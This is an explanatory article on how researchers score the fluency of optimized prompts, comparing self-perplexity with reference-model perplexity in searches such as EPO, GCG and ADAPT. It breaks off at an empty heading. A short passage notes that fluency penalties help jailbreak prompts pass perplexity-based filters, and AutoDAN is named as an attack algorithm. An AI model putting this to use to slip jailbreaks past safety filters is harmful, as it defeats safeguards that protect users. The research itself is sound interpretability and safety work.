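# Measuring the fluency of optimized prompts: self-perplexity versus reference-model perplexity

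## What is measured when an optimized prompt is called fluent?

Interpretability research tries to explain what the parts of a trained neural network do. A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text (a token is a word or a fragment of a word). Researchers often ask which texts make a given part of the model respond. They can look for these texts in a large collection, or build them with a program that changes a prompt one token at a time and keeps the changes that strengthen the response. This search produces an optimized prompt. An unrestricted search tends to return unreadable strings, so researchers add a score for fluency, usually perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. They then have to decide which language model should compute the perplexity, and whether predictability is what the prompt's reader needs.

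### Features and the texts that activate them

A feature is a measurable quantity inside a model that responds to some property of the text. It may be a single neuron or a direction in the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the term has no satisfying formal definition. Neurons are hard to use as units of study because many respond to several unrelated kinds of text. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which works as long as only a few are active at once.

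A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network for recovering those features. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers. Training pushes most of these numbers to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original vector from the few that remain. Each position in the list is an SAE latent, a term researchers often prefer because "feature" already has several meanings. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025), for instance, used SAEs with about 16,000 latents, which other researchers had trained on layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The activation of a latent on a prompt is the number at its position, which a search tries to raise.

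The simplest way to learn what a feature responds to is to run the model over a large text collection and read the passages on which the feature is most active, its max-activating examples. One pass over the collection serves thousands of features, so a broad survey takes relatively little compute. But readers project their own concepts onto the examples. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the model BERT in which annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which collection the examples came from, and they add that even arbitrarily chosen directions often yield a plausible theme. Properties can also occur together in a collection. If most passages on some subject are in French, a reader cannot tell from the examples whether the feature responds to the subject or to the language.

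Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, describe a neuron in layer 10 of the open language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Their search, which could vary the text freely, also found the misspelling "exmaple" and doubled forms such as "ie for example", which a scan of ordinary text would be very unlikely to reach. They compared the optimized prompts with the top 64 examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. At one typical level of predictability, the optimized prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than anything in the collection.

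Max-activating examples are still useful. Some critics of synthesized inputs argue that natural examples may be better for interpretation, and the strongest prompts can mislead readers about a feature's ordinary behaviour. For instance, the "example" neuron responds to many other things at activations up to about 5, and a reader who saw only the strongest prompts would miss all of them.

### Why an unconstrained search returns gibberish

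Maximizing activation does not favour readable text. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the size GPT-2 uses, allows more than 10^56 strings of twelve tokens, and only a tiny fraction of them are readable English. A search that scores only activation will therefore almost always find its best string among the unreadable ones. Cardoso and colleagues describe the usual output of one such search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), as incoherent sequences that mix languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments.

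The remedy is a fluency penalty, a term that lowers a prompt's score as the text becomes less predictable. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the algorithm that Thompson and colleagues built on GCG, applies the penalty at several strengths at once and returns a range of prompts. For one neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, the prompt "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" has an activation of 2.59 and a perplexity of 82. At the other end of the range, a prompt that begins "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense" has an activation of 6.71 and a perplexity of about 156,500. The first prompt is clearly more readable, but it is still hardly good English, since it has a stray bracket near the start and breaks off in what is probably the word "Chapter".

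### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model takes in a text from left to right. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came. For a prompt of n tokens t₁ to tₙ,

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms the unit is nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of this average:

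$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{H} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* describes perplexity as a weighted average of the number of ways the text could continue. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Take a prompt of four tokens and two models that agree on every token except the third.

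| Token | Probability under model A | Negative log | Probability under model B | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 3.912 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Cross-entropy | | 2.07 | | 1.50 |
| Perplexity | | 7.95 | | 4.47 |

The same prompt has a 44 per cent lower perplexity under model B, perhaps because the third token is a technical term that was more common in B's training text. In a prompt this short, one rare token can dominate the score, and the third token accounts for nearly half of model A's total.

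Real models differ far more than this. *N-gram Language Models* reports the perplexity of 1.5 million words from the Wall Street Journal under three simple models. The perplexity is 962 under a model that uses only the frequency of each word, 170 under one that also uses the preceding word, and 109 under one that uses the two preceding words. Because perplexity depends on both the text and the model, a perplexity figure is incomplete without the model's name.

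Perplexity also depends on how the text is split into tokens and how the first token is handled. Models split text differently, so per-token perplexities from two models are strictly comparable only when their vocabularies are identical. The first token has no text before it. A start-of-text marker can supply a context, but the sample code in Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* leaves the first token out of the average. Doing so lowers model A's perplexity in the example from 7.95 to 7.37. The difference would be negligible for a long document, but it can matter for optimized prompts, which are often only a dozen tokens long.

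### Why short prompts need their own baseline

A short prompt tends to have higher perplexity than a long document of similar quality, because its tokens have less text before them to help the model predict them. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) notes from earlier work that average perplexity falls with a token's position in the text. Readers who know perplexity from reports on whole documents will expect good text to score around 20. For example, Hugging Face measures 19.44 for GPT-2 large on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, when the model processes the text in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap so that more tokens have a long stretch of text before them.

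Short texts have much higher perplexity than longer ones. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, scored 2,786 passages from WikiText-2 with GPT-2 large. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, although all came from carefully edited articles. A ten-token sentence, "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity", scores 187.9. The seventeen-token sentence before it in the article scores 77.3, and the two joined together score 60.6. The values become relatively stable only above about 100 tokens.

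A perplexity of 100 is therefore ordinary for a phrase, though it would be poor for a page. As a baseline for their own prompts, Thompson and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of 12-token slices of the Pile under Pythia-12B and found a mean of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1.

| 12-token slices of the Pile under Pythia-12B | Cross-entropy (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.7 | about 40 |
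| One standard deviation above | 4.8 | about 121 |
| Two standard deviations above | 5.9 | about 365 |

On this basis they treat a prompt with a cross-entropy below 6 as within the range of ordinary text. The prompt about "discoursing agencies" has a perplexity of 82, which is well within one standard deviation of the mean.

Adding a fixed amount to the cross-entropy multiplies the perplexity by a fixed factor, which here is roughly three for each standard deviation. The value of 40 is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, which is lower than the average of the slices' perplexities. If the cross-entropies followed a normal distribution, the average perplexity would be about 74. A paper that averages perplexities will therefore report a different number from one that averages cross-entropies, even for the same prompts. The baseline holds only for this length, collection and judge model,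 so it has to be measured again if any of them changes.

### Five meanings of "fluent"

In language technology, fluency usually refers to grammar, spelling, word choice and style. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition before adopting cross-entropy as a proxy for it. Papers on optimized prompts use the word more loosely. It can mean that a text is predictable, grammatical, coherent, likely to occur in real use, or helpful to a person trying to understand the feature it targets. Perplexity measures only how predictable the text is to one particular model.

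Grammar is the best-studied point of difference. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence s as a sum over the messages m it might express and over whether the speaker followed the rules (g = 1) or made an error (g = 0):

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m,g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

An unusual message lowers the probability of a sentence however well formed it is. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. Probability distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences fairly well when the two express nearly the same message. The models that Hu and colleagues studied gave the higher probability to the grammatical version in about 80 per cent of such pairs. Pooling sentences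 with different messages gave poor separation, measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one. None of the scores they tried had an area above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Average log-probability per token, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, was among the better scores.

A prompt search is closer to the pooled case. Replacing one token usually changes both what the text says and how well it says it, so a drop in cross-entropy may mean better grammar or only a more common message. To test whether classifiers that read a model's activations detect grammar or only probability, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fits them on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones.

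A prompt can also contain a misspelling and still have a typical cross-entropy. One of the EPO prompts for the "example" neuron reads "company-phone-number,email-address Exsample". It has a misspelled word and no sentence structure, but its cross-entropy is 3.89, almost exactly the average for a slice of the Pile.

Coherence is whether the parts of a text make sense together. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) compares coherence with perplexity on text generated by models whose internal activations had been altered. Perplexity under Llama-3.1-8B, a separate and stronger model, did not align with the coherence scores. The suspected cause is repetition, which makes a text highly predictable but also a poor answer.

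How likely a prompt is to occur in real use matters most to safety researchers, who want to find inputs that could trigger harmful behaviour after release. Graham and colleagues expect fluent inputs to occur more often in deployment and to be harder to detect. Perplexity is only an indirect guide to how likely an input is in deployment, because it reflects the judge's training text, which may be quite different from the messages users type. For example, "exmaple" is a common typing error, though it is a bad token sequence by most standards.

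Fluency seems to help people understand the feature less than one might expect. When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, human ratings of how interpretable the prompts were hardly changed. They point out that the penalty has a clear purpose in research on jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, because such prompts may have to pass filters that reject high-perplexity text. Prompts used to study features don't have to pass such filters.

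Incoherent text can be informative. In one *ContextBench* task, a story about a politician's healthcare plan can end by calling the plan "sound" or "rash", and the search must rewrite a sentence in the middle so that the model favours "rash". EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." This is nonsense in the story, but it shows that the medical meaning of "rash" was enough to change the model's prediction, which a smoother sentence might have hidden.

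### Three judges and a misleading term

The judge that scores a prompt's naturalness can be the model whose feature is under study, which gives self-perplexity, or a different language model, which gives reference-model perplexity. Human readers can also be the judge, rating the prompt for grammar, for sense or for how clearly it reveals the feature, depending on what the researcher asks them.

The term "self-cross-entropy" can cause confusion between the two kinds of perplexity. Thompson and colleagues use it for the quantity that EPO penalizes, and Cardoso and colleagues use it too. "Self" refers to the prompt, not to the model that scores it. The scoring model predicts each prompt token from the tokens before it, with no outside text as a target. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* explicitly allows the feature to belong to a different model from the one that computes the cross-entropy,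 provided that both split text into the same tokens. Its experiments used Pythia-12B in both roles, for simplicity, so those scores are self-perplexities. Because the term alone doesn't show this, readers have to check which model did the scoring in each paper that uses it.

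## What happens when the model under study judges its own prompts?

Searches for text that activates a feature usually measure fluency by self-perplexity. Thompson and colleagues used it in their original experiments, and later versions of EPO for SAE latents kept it. The studied model's own perplexity scores then influence the search at several points, some easy to overlook.

### The search step by step

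EPO looks for the prompt t that maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

Here f(t) is the activation of the feature, H(t) is the cross-entropy of the prompt, and the weight λ is the number of units of activation that the search trades for a reduction in cross-entropy of one nat per token. f can be a neuron, an SAE latent, any other direction in the activations, or one of the model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into next-token probabilities. It only has to be differentiable, so that the program can compute how it responds to small changes in the input.

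No single λ suits every feature, so EPO uses several at once. Thompson and colleagues used eight values between 0.1 and 10, each about 1.9 times the one before, and a population of eight prompts. Each prompt started as 12 random tokens. The program then repeated the following round 300 times.

1. **Gradient.** The program writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. A backward pass through the model then estimates, for each position and each token in the vocabulary, how L would change if that token stood there.
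2. **Shortlist.** At each position the program keeps the 512 tokens with the best estimates.
3. **Replacement.** Each prompt produces 32 variants. A variant differs from its parent in one token, which comes from the shortlist for a randomly chosen position. Eight prompts therefore give 256 candidates.
4. **Scoring.** The model reads every candidate, and the program records its activation and its cross-entropy.
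5. **Selection.** For each of the eight values of λ, the program keeps the candidate with the highest L. One candidate may win at several values. When Thompson and colleagues required eight different winners, the results were substantially worse.

The program also restarts every 30 rounds. It draws a random value of λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best prompt at that value and discards the rest. The set of prompts is poor at first, but within ten rounds it is typically better at every level of fluency. Restarts are necessary because a search by single replacements often gets stuck. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0, which doesn't use the judge.

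EPO first uses self-perplexity in the gradient step, because the gradient estimates cover the whole objective and not only the activation. A token that would make the text much less predictable may therefore never reach the shortlist. EPO uses self-perplexity again at selection and at a restart, when one value of λ determines which prompt survives. After the search, a researcher usually uses the same perplexities to choose which prompt to read.

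In the rough experience of Thompson and colleagues, shortening the shortlist makes the search converge faster but gives significantly less fluent prompts. They also considered handling fluency outside the gradient, as the earlier attack algorithm AutoDAN does. They thought this would probably make the penalty more reliable, but it would have added another setting to tune.

Replacing a token changes the cross-entropy because the new token has its own probability given the text before it, and because it changes the probability of every token after it. This makes some good prompts hard to reach. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing only one leaves a broken word to which the judge assigns a low probability, and the activation may not rise enough to compensate. Replacing both might improve both activation and fluency, but the basic algorithm never replaces two tokens at once.

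### The frontier for "dog"

In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B predict the word "dog" next. The quantity f was the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token, so f is positive when "dog" is the model's top prediction. The program rejected every prompt that contained the letters "dog". Two runs gave a Pareto frontier of seven prompts, five of which appear here.

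| Logit difference | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 0.97 | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 3.24 | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 4.57 | 6,718 | canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | begins "canine reading Bh triv" |

Changing "a" to "your" is a good tradeoff because it raises the logit difference by 2.55 and the cross-entropy by only 0.23 nats. The last step in the table is a very poor tradeoff, since it nearly triples perplexity and raises the logit difference by 0.05.

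Applying the objective to three of these prompts shows how λ chooses between them.

| Prompt | f | H | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1.39 | L at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 4.51 | 0.5 | −5.3 | **−44.1** |
| "canine not running is shown …" | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.7 | **−4.2** | −50.1 |
| "canine not running="{{ …" | 4.57 | 8.81 | **3.7** | −7.7 | −83.6 |

At the lowest weight the prompt with stray code symbols wins, and at the highest weight the nearly grammatical sentence about animals does.

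Other features have differently shaped frontiers. For neuron 2 in layer 12, "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" has an activation of 4.61 and a perplexity of 57, while the strongest prompt on the frontier reaches 6.78 at a perplexity of about 14,600. Fairly ordinary text can therefore produce more than two thirds of the maximum activation for this neuron, whereas the most fluent "dog" prompt does not make "dog" the top prediction. A researcher who fixed λ in advance would not know which kind of feature to expect.

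The seven "dog" prompts are variations on two prompts, one opening with "animaux" and the other with "canine". Cardoso and colleagues see this as a general weakness. Selection draws on the whole population, so variants of a single successful prompt soon fill all the places, and the search mostly produces more and less fluent versions of one idea. In their comparison on 486 SAE latents, EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on only 36.8 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours GCG, because their version of GCG improved six prompts independently and counted the best.

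Many EPO prompts also stop in the middle of a word, as the one for layer 12 does with "un". The cross-entropy formula allows this because it scores each token given the text before it and adds nothing for what is missing afterwards. A fragment at the end is therefore penalized only for its own improbability. Such an ending can help the search. For a neuron in layer 27, replacing the full stop after "I think Jace is the best" with the letter "m" raises the activation from −0.11 to 2.27, while perplexity rises only from 25 to 29. The same limitation applies to any model that scores text from left to right in this way.

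### What self-judging saves

The practical argument for scoring prompts with the model under study is that it saves computation. When a language model processes a prompt, it computes the activations in its layers and then a probability distribution for the next token at every position, so one forward pass supplies both f and H. The search program of Cardoso and colleagues, for instance, stores each candidate's activations and logits from the same pass.

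This matters because one EPO run at the settings above scores about 77,000 prompts. The run takes about 200 seconds on a single graphics card. A separate model used to judge fluency would have to process every prompt as well, and it would need additional memory.

Using the model as its own judge saves less computation for features in early layers. The activation of a neuron in layer 2 is available after a small part of the forward pass, and only the cross-entropy requires the remaining layers. A small separate judge could then need less computation than those remaining layers in a large model. However, a separate judge that takes part in the gradient step also needs a backward pass. Graham and colleagues report that the backward pass dominates both time and memory, and they measured 1.05 seconds for one combined forward and backward step on Gemma 2 2B with eight prompts.

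The other practical advantage of self-judging is that the activation and the cross-entropy automatically share a vocabulary. They must use the same list of tokens because the gradient estimates how L changes when one token replaces another. A judge with a different vocabulary could still score finished candidates as plain text, but it could not contribute to the gradient in this form.

### Does the model approximate its own training text?

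There is also a theoretical argument for having the model judge its own prompts. A feature forms during training because it helps the model predict its training text. Very different text may activate the feature by accident, without revealing its ordinary function. The best fluency score would therefore measure how likely a prompt is to occur in the training text. Developers often keep that text private, but they trained the model to imitate it, so the model's own probabilities may be the nearest available substitute.

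In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) relied on the same assumption for a different purpose. They had each model generate about 100 million tokens from only a start-of-text marker and trained SAEs on the result. They then trained a second SAE from a different random seed and counted the latents that reappeared, meaning those whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a partner in the other SAE. Latents that depend on the random seed are less likely to reflect something in the model itself.

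| Text used to train SAEs on Pythia-2.8B | Latents that reappeared |
|---|---|
| Generated by Pythia-2.8B | 29.1% |
| Generated by Pythia-1.4B | 22.9% |
| Alpaca (instructions and answers) | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct (instructions and answers) | 22.1% |
| FLAN (instructions and answers) | 12.8% |

The second row is the most relevant to the choice of judge. Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B were trained on the same data, yet each did better with its own text than with the other's. The smaller model scored 71.5 per cent with its own text and 68.9 per cent with the larger model's. A model's distribution seems to have features that even a closely related model does not reproduce.

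However, SAEs trained on ordinary web text were usually more stable than SAEs trained on generated text. In a comparison of five models from the GPT-2, Llama and Gemma families, this was true for all five models when the web text came from the Pile and for four when it came from FineWeb. But when Cho and colleagues used the SAEs' output to classify texts, the SAEs trained on generated text performed best in 12 of 18 comparisons. Text generated by the model is therefore a usable substitute for its training text, but not clearly a better one than a large sample of real text.

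This evidence is indirect because Cho and colleagues sampled from the model, which produces typical text. A prompt search with a high λ instead looks for the most probable text that still activates the feature, and the most probable strings under a language model can be quite unlike anything people write. The published EPO prompts for six neurons are not that extreme. The lowest perplexity among them is 24.8, a cross-entropy of 3.2, which is about half a standard deviation below the average for a 12-token slice of the Pile.

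Thompson and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They chose 50 random directions in the activations at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. For each direction, they looked for the strongest response in three ways: with 1,024 random prompts, with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile, and with EPO. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO gave the strongest responses. When they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the results were broadly similar, but the scan of real text gave slightly stronger responses. This is weak evidence that low self-perplexity keeps a search near the training text, because random directions are not features the model learned, and because EPO exceeded real text for the "example" neuron even at ordinary levels of cross-entropy.

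If self-perplexity kept the search close to the text on which a feature formed, it might also help the search find the right pattern. Cardoso and colleagues tested a version of this idea, that a fluency penalty would keep GCG from getting stuck in gibberish. They added a self-perplexity penalty with weights (λ) of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on 50 SAE latents, chosen to include many difficult ones. Higher weights lowered the activations across the whole set. Their own algorithm, ADAPT, therefore keeps the penalty low in the early rounds and gradually raises it towards a maximum weight of 3.

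### Odd tokens in the first position

A model's probabilities can be a poor guide to real text at particular positions. In 2024, researchers ran their own version of EPO on SAE latents from the instruction-tuned Gemma 1 2B and found that the prompts kept beginning with word fragments such as " increa", " secon" and " maneu". Real text hardly ever starts that way, but given only the start-of-text marker, the model assigned much of its probability to these fragments, so the fluency penalty favoured them.

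One position can matter a great deal in a short prompt. That version of EPO used 20-token prompts and values of λ from 1 to 20. Suppose the model gives a fragment 100 times the probability of a sensible word as the first token. Choosing the fragment lowers the negative log-probability at that position by 4.6 nats, which lowers the average over 20 tokens by 0.23 nats. At λ = 20, this has the same effect on the objective as 4.6 more units of activation. The search would keep the fragment unless a sensible opening raised the activation by more than that or made the later tokens much more predictable.

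The researchers solved the problem by placing the usual chat prefix before the prompt. This prefix consists of the start-of-text marker followed by the marker that opens a user's turn. After it, the model predicts the beginning of a message, so the first tokens made sense, although they were still not diverse. The fix takes almost no effort, but someone has to notice the fault first, and the average perplexity does not reveal it because the fault lowers that average.

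Results from Cho and colleagues suggest that the first position is also unusual in a later Gemma model. In 121 million generated tokens, the texts from Gemma 2 2B began with only about 1,000 different tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the vocabulary. The share was 8 to 10 per cent for the Llama models and 21 per cent for GPT-2 small. Cho and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety explains why generated text gave less stable SAEs than web text, and they suggest sampling the first token uniformly from the vocabulary instead. A prompt search could similarly leave the first token out of the average, so that its own probability doesn't affect the score.

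### When the feature and the judge respond to the same thing

The two terms of the EPO objective are meant to conflict, so that a prompt gains activation by losing fluency. For some features, however, the same text can satisfy both terms. Repetition is the clearest case. A language model easily predicts the next item in a repeated sequence, so repeated text has low self-perplexity, and it is also the text that most activates a feature that detects repetition. The run on Gemma 1 2B included a latent that responds to the same token occurring several times. This latent was easy to activate, and the repetition was very prominent even in the prompts with lower perplexity. For such a feature, the frontier shrinks towards a single kind of prompt, and low perplexity does not show that the text is natural.

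The "dog" experiment would have had the same problem if it had not banned the word from the prompt. Thompson and colleagues report that without the ban, the search often just repeats the target token. After several repetitions, the model predicts another, which raises the target's logit and lowers the cross-entropy of the later copies in the prompt.

In these cases the feature and the judge respond to the same property of the text. A separate language model would also assign low perplexity to the repeated text, so replacing the judge doesn't remove this kind of coupling.

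When a model judges its own prompts, the feature under study also helps compute the judge's probabilities. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the final layer that control how confident the model is. "Entropy neurons" write to directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits, but they increase the size of the activation vector. Because the model rescales this vector before computing the logits, a larger vector leads to smaller logits and a flatter distribution, usually without changing the top prediction. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama 2. They also found "token frequency neurons", which move the predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of words.

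Suppose a search raises the activation of an entropy neuron in the middle of a prompt, which flattens the model's prediction for the next token. If the next token is the one the model rated most likely, its probability falls and the prompt looks less fluent. If the next token is very unlikely, its probability may rise, so nonsense is penalized less. Stolfo and colleagues saw the corresponding pattern in ordinary text, where neurons that lower confidence made the model's predictions worse when it was right and better when it was wrong. The search would therefore be changing how the model scores the rest of the prompt.

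Stolfo and colleagues did not study prompt searches, so the size of this effect on optimized prompts is unknown. It is probably small for most features, since a single neuron or latent is only one of many influences on the output. It also depends on where the search measures the activation. ADAPT uses the activation at the prompt's last token, which can affect only the prediction of the token after the prompt, and that prediction is not part of the fluency score. The risk is greater when the search counts activations at every position. Judging fluency with a separate model would avoid this risk.

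Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons also make the model less confident when it continues a repeated sequence, which limits the loss if the sequence suddenly changes. A search for text that activates an entropy neuron might therefore find repeated sequences, which have low self-perplexity even though the neuron raises it.

### When the model also proposes the tokens

The original EPO takes replacement tokens from the gradient shortlist. Later searches also take them from the model's own predictions. In a "logit-swap", the program picks a position and replaces its token with one drawn from those the model predicts as likely after the preceding text. An insertion chooses a token in the same way but adds it to the prompt. Cardoso and colleagues used logit-swaps for 20 per cent of the steps in their version of EPO and half of the steps in ADAPT. ADAPT also builds its starting prompts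 from likely next tokens, using a beam search that extends many prompts in parallel and keeps the best.

A good reason to do this is that the gradient is an unreliable guide. It describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change. Cardoso and colleagues took prompts from earlier GCG runs on 50 latents and, at each step, generated 64 replacements by gradient and 64 from the model's predictions. Among the gradient's proposals, high-ranked tokens were hardly more likely to improve the activation than low-ranked ones, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. Many of the useful tokens that the model proposed had a very poor gradient rank. Most of the lowest-ranked of these were punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient seems to undervalue systematically.

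The starting text matters too. In another of their experiments, GCG did better in 62 per cent of cases when it started from a prompt the model had written than when it started from random tokens.

The disadvantage is that the model under study now affects which texts the search tries as well as how they score. It limits the candidates even at λ = 0, when the objective contains no fluency term. If the program draws only from the tokens that make up the top 95 per cent of the model's probability, as in the experiment with 64 proposals, it cannot try any other token at that position. Some latents respond to a single unusual token, and a search that used only the model's proposals could miss it unless the preceding text made it likely. Mixing the two sources, as ADAPT does, reduces this risk.

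A likely token also gains twice: the model proposes it more often, and it then receives a better fluency score. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, describe a search that corrects for this. Their aim is to recover a question q that leads a model to a given answer a, so their target is an output and not a feature. They draw questions in proportion to P(a, q), the probability of the question and the answer together, and the model's own probability for the question serves as the measure of fluency. The program moves from q to a changed question q′ with probability

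$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(a,q')\,Q(q \mid q')}{P(a,q)\,Q(q' \mid q)}\right)$$

where Q(q′ | q) is the probability of proposing q′ when the current question is q. This is the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard method for sampling from a complicated distribution. Suppose that the model proposes a new token x′ in place of x at position i, given the text before it. The ratio of the two Q terms is then p(x | q₁…qᵢ₋₁) / p(x′ | q₁…qᵢ₋₁). The same two probabilities occur the other way up in the ratio of the P terms, so they cancel. What remains is how well the rest of the question and the answer follow from the new token. The preference for x′ itself counts only once, in the proposal.

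EPO and ADAPT make no such correction. They search for the best prompt rather than draw a representative sample, so the double advantage doesn't break any mathematical guarantee. But it narrows the range of text they explore, and a set of prompts from such a search doesn't show how the activating texts are distributed.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested their method on 371 question-answer pairs with a small Llama model. For the answer "Roger Federer", their sampler produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". GCG with a self-perplexity penalty, starting from random tokens, produced "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". A language model judged the sampler's question more plausible in 329 cases. The comparison was uneven because the sampler started from a readable question written by a model trained to work backwards from answers. When GCG with the penalty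 started from the same kind of question, its fluency improved greatly and came close to the sampler's. Apparently, a self-perplexity penalty keeps text readable more easily than it makes random tokens readable.

The model under study can also remain the judge while other models propose changes to the prompts. Graham and colleagues tried this in two ways. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 rounds. In EPO-Inpainting, LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, replaces some of the tokens every 15 rounds. The method keeps the most activating quarter of the tokens and a random selection of the others, and LLaDA replaces the rest. On a typical run, the calls to GPT-4o add about 13 per cent to the computing time and the calls to LLaDA add about 3 per cent.

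The source of the proposals had a large effect on fluency. With GPT-4o as the assistant, the average cross-entropy of the prompts was 8.46. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini it was 5.38, which corresponds to a perplexity about 20 times lower, although the fluency score was the same. GPT-4o-mini mostly smoothed the text. GPT-4o stayed closer to the wording that EPO had found, and its prompts changed the model's predictions somewhat more.

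## Why do repeated and template texts get low perplexity?

Repeated words, licence notices and numbered lists are easy for a language model to predict. Models copy text from earlier in the same passage, memorize wording that recurs in their training data, and give their highest probabilities to text unlike what people usually write. These tendencies are common to language models in general, whichever one is used to measure perplexity.

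### How models copy earlier text

A surname or technical term usually occurs more than once in an ordinary document, so a model can often predict the next token by finding an earlier match. Researchers have traced much of this ability to induction heads, which are a type of attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace", with each name a single token, and later repeats "Ada". Another head has already recorded, at the position of "Lovelace", that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head attends to that position and raises the probability of "Lovelace". This procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on nonsense.

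Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, measured how much of a normal training text a model could predict by copying. They counted tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same context window, and these made up 31.7 per cent of 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. They also tested a one-billion-parameter model on 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again. After 5,000 training steps, it predicted the last token correctly in 93.7 per cent of cases. Accuracy was only 13.3 per cent when the training objective left out the copyable tokens, but 93.5 per cent when it left out the same number of tokens at random. Models therefore learn to copy because copying helps them predict ordinary text, and they then also copy in meaningless sequences.

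Copying also grows stronger with each repeat. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, each repeated up to 100 times. In all three sets, more than 90 per cent of the tokens had a higher probability on their second appearance than on their first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they reached a ceiling. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was weaker for random tokens than for real sentences, whose probabilities reached a high ceiling after only a few copies.

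People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia collection that Xu and colleagues used, only about 0.02 per cent of sentences repeated the one before. They suspect that the model learns copying as a shortcut, because names and set phrases recur in long documents, and that it goes on copying when a whole sentence recurs.

The effect also occurs in larger and newer models. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating a sentence ten times significantly raised its probability in every model tested. The models came from two families, one of which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Even one repeated token was enough to start the effect.

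*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared two ways of making a model repeat the same phrase, using three sizes of Pythia, the family that Thompson and colleagues used for EPO. In one, the model continued the opening of a human sentence and fell into a loop on its own. In the other, the prompt already contained the phrase twice. Although the output was identical, the spontaneous loops had high probabilities from the start, while the prompted ones began low and rose steeply over the first few cycles. Some attention heads contributed in both cases and others in only one. Correcting for a single copying mechanism might therefore remove only part of repetition's effect on perplexity.

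### The arithmetic of repetition

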